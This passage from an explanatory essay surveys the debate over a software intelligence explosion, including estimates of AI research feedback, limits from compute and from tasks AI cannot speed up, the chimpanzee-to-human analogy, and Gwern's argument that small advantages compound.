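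Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also consider the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain. They think the data are weak and the model is probably wrong in important respects. They recommend targeted experiments. For instance, a developer could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

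Forecasting how fast an intelligence explosion would be takes even more guesswork. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, objected that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The reader agreed that rough estimates can be useful, but worried that the formal presentation would make these look better supported than they are.

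### Whether the feedback was strong enough in 2026

People still did much of the research in 2026, so research effort did not yet rise in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked how much research effort each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to add for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

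Their calculation has three steps. First, models have gained about 6.5 ECI points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The team assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. Second, it assumes a return to research of one, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Third, for the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency must be enough to double research effort, so each point must increase effort by roughly 15%.

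Unlike the result of Felten's equation, this result does not depend on the size of an ECI point. If Epoch split every point in two, a doubling of efficiency would add nine points, and each point would have to add half as much effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises effort by slightly less than 50%, but self-sustaining acceleration would require effort to double. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but seemed to be getting stronger.

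If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch's article estimates, and effort still triples, the threshold falls to between 7% and 8% per point, below the 9% figure. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and engineering is only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, below both thresholds. The evidence therefore favours Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, but not strongly enough to rule out the opposite.

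An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This increase shows how much more OpenAI relied on AI, but also that research effort was growing quickly. If efficiency gains did not speed up to match, the return to research was falling.

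Progress can accelerate without meeting the threshold, because AI companies keep buying chips and hiring people. So the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself, even though METR found that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Higher revenue also pays for more chips, which creates a slower feedback loop that the 15% figure leaves out.

### What could slow the loop

Thorstad argues that, as in Amdahl's law, the parts of AI development that AI can't speed up will limit the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues give an example where training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one. If each part initially uses half of the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Improving that part alone can't more than double the overall efficiency.

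They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". AI might quickly optimise the parts of its own development that are easy to check, such as how efficiently a program uses a chip. But a program that already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Progress would then slow until AI gets better at the harder parts, such as designing new kinds of model.

Progress might also speed up only in some areas. AI could get much better at improving algorithms, which a computer can test automatically, but improve more slowly at work that depends on judgement or scarce data. The number of operations needed to train a model could then fall faster and faster while the wider economy changed little.

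The computing power needed for experiments is another constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other development. A million automated researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for the same chips. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and add that training each new generation of model can take months. In the accelerating column of the table, the fifth doubling takes three months, so a three-month training run would take up all of that time. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so both could keep getting shorter.

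Better algorithms may also need more computing power to improve capability. In an extreme example by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by either T or algorithm quality, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Existing algorithms do seem to help large training runs more than small ones. This may be inherent to algorithms, or it may only be because researchers had reason to look for algorithms that help large runs while their computing power was growing. If computing power stopped growing, they might find algorithms that suit smaller runs.

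### From chimpanzees to humans

Similar arguments predate modern language models. In a 2010 online debate, one side argued that each significant increase in capability takes a doubling of resources, whether in chess, rocketry or animal brains. Human evolution is the obvious exception. Brain size in the human lineage roughly tripled over five or six million years. That is only 1.6 doublings, yet it produced a species that could do algebra and go to the Moon.

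Defenders of the rule explained this by saying that the chimpanzee brain was already excellent at vision, movement and social life, and that evolution filled in one missing ability, symbolic thought. They did not expect AI to make such a leap, because researchers were working on all of its abilities at once. They also noted that engineers can copy each other's inventions, whereas one species can't copy another's genes, so no single group would get far ahead.

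Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement, replied that chimpanzees were not lopsided. They were complete animals, well suited to their surroundings, and nobody looking at them would have noticed a gap. Yet a modest change could enormously increase what they could do, and he saw no reason to think it was the only such change. Another participant objected that the rule left out how greater intelligence feeds back into the design of intelligence.

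The chimpanzee example is good evidence that the rule has exceptions, but a weak guide to how common they are. It is a single case, and much of what separates people from chimpanzees is knowledge that people have built up over thousands of generations. More recently, AlphaFold used a new method to make a large gain in a short time, but only in one subject, and it did not then improve itself.

### What a small advantage can do

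In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern challenges a different step in the argument, claiming that a small advantage can have large consequences even if returns diminish steeply and there is no intelligence explosion. The essay responds to Ramez Naam, who had argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (the square root of two is about 1.4, which is 70% of two). Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor. It could also obtain more computing power, which Naam's calculation holds fixed.

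Gwern also questions the use of complexity theory, which Felten relied on for his intuition about machine design. Many of its results concern exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities gets rapidly harder as the number of cities grows. Yet researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for practical uses such as planning deliveries.

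Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of about 2,882. With that gap, Komodo would be expected to score 94% in a single game and, ignoring draws, to win 99.8% of five-game matches. Likewise, an investor who does slightly better than others every year can become very rich, and a runner who is a fraction of a second faster wins the race.

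This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from a flattening curve that AI will matter little. It applies best to competition, where coming first brings most of the reward. Weather forecasting has no opponent to beat, so a forecast that is 1% more accurate may be worth only about 1% more.

Copying an AI can also have large effects without an explosion. If a company can train one AI that works as well as a person, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. On the CITP blog, a reader made a similar point, asking Felten why it wouldn't count as explosive if machines stopped growing up and started "growing out". Felten answered that people could already make practically unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess players, but had little reason to do so. The reader replied that a machine equally good at picking stocks or running a country would be different.
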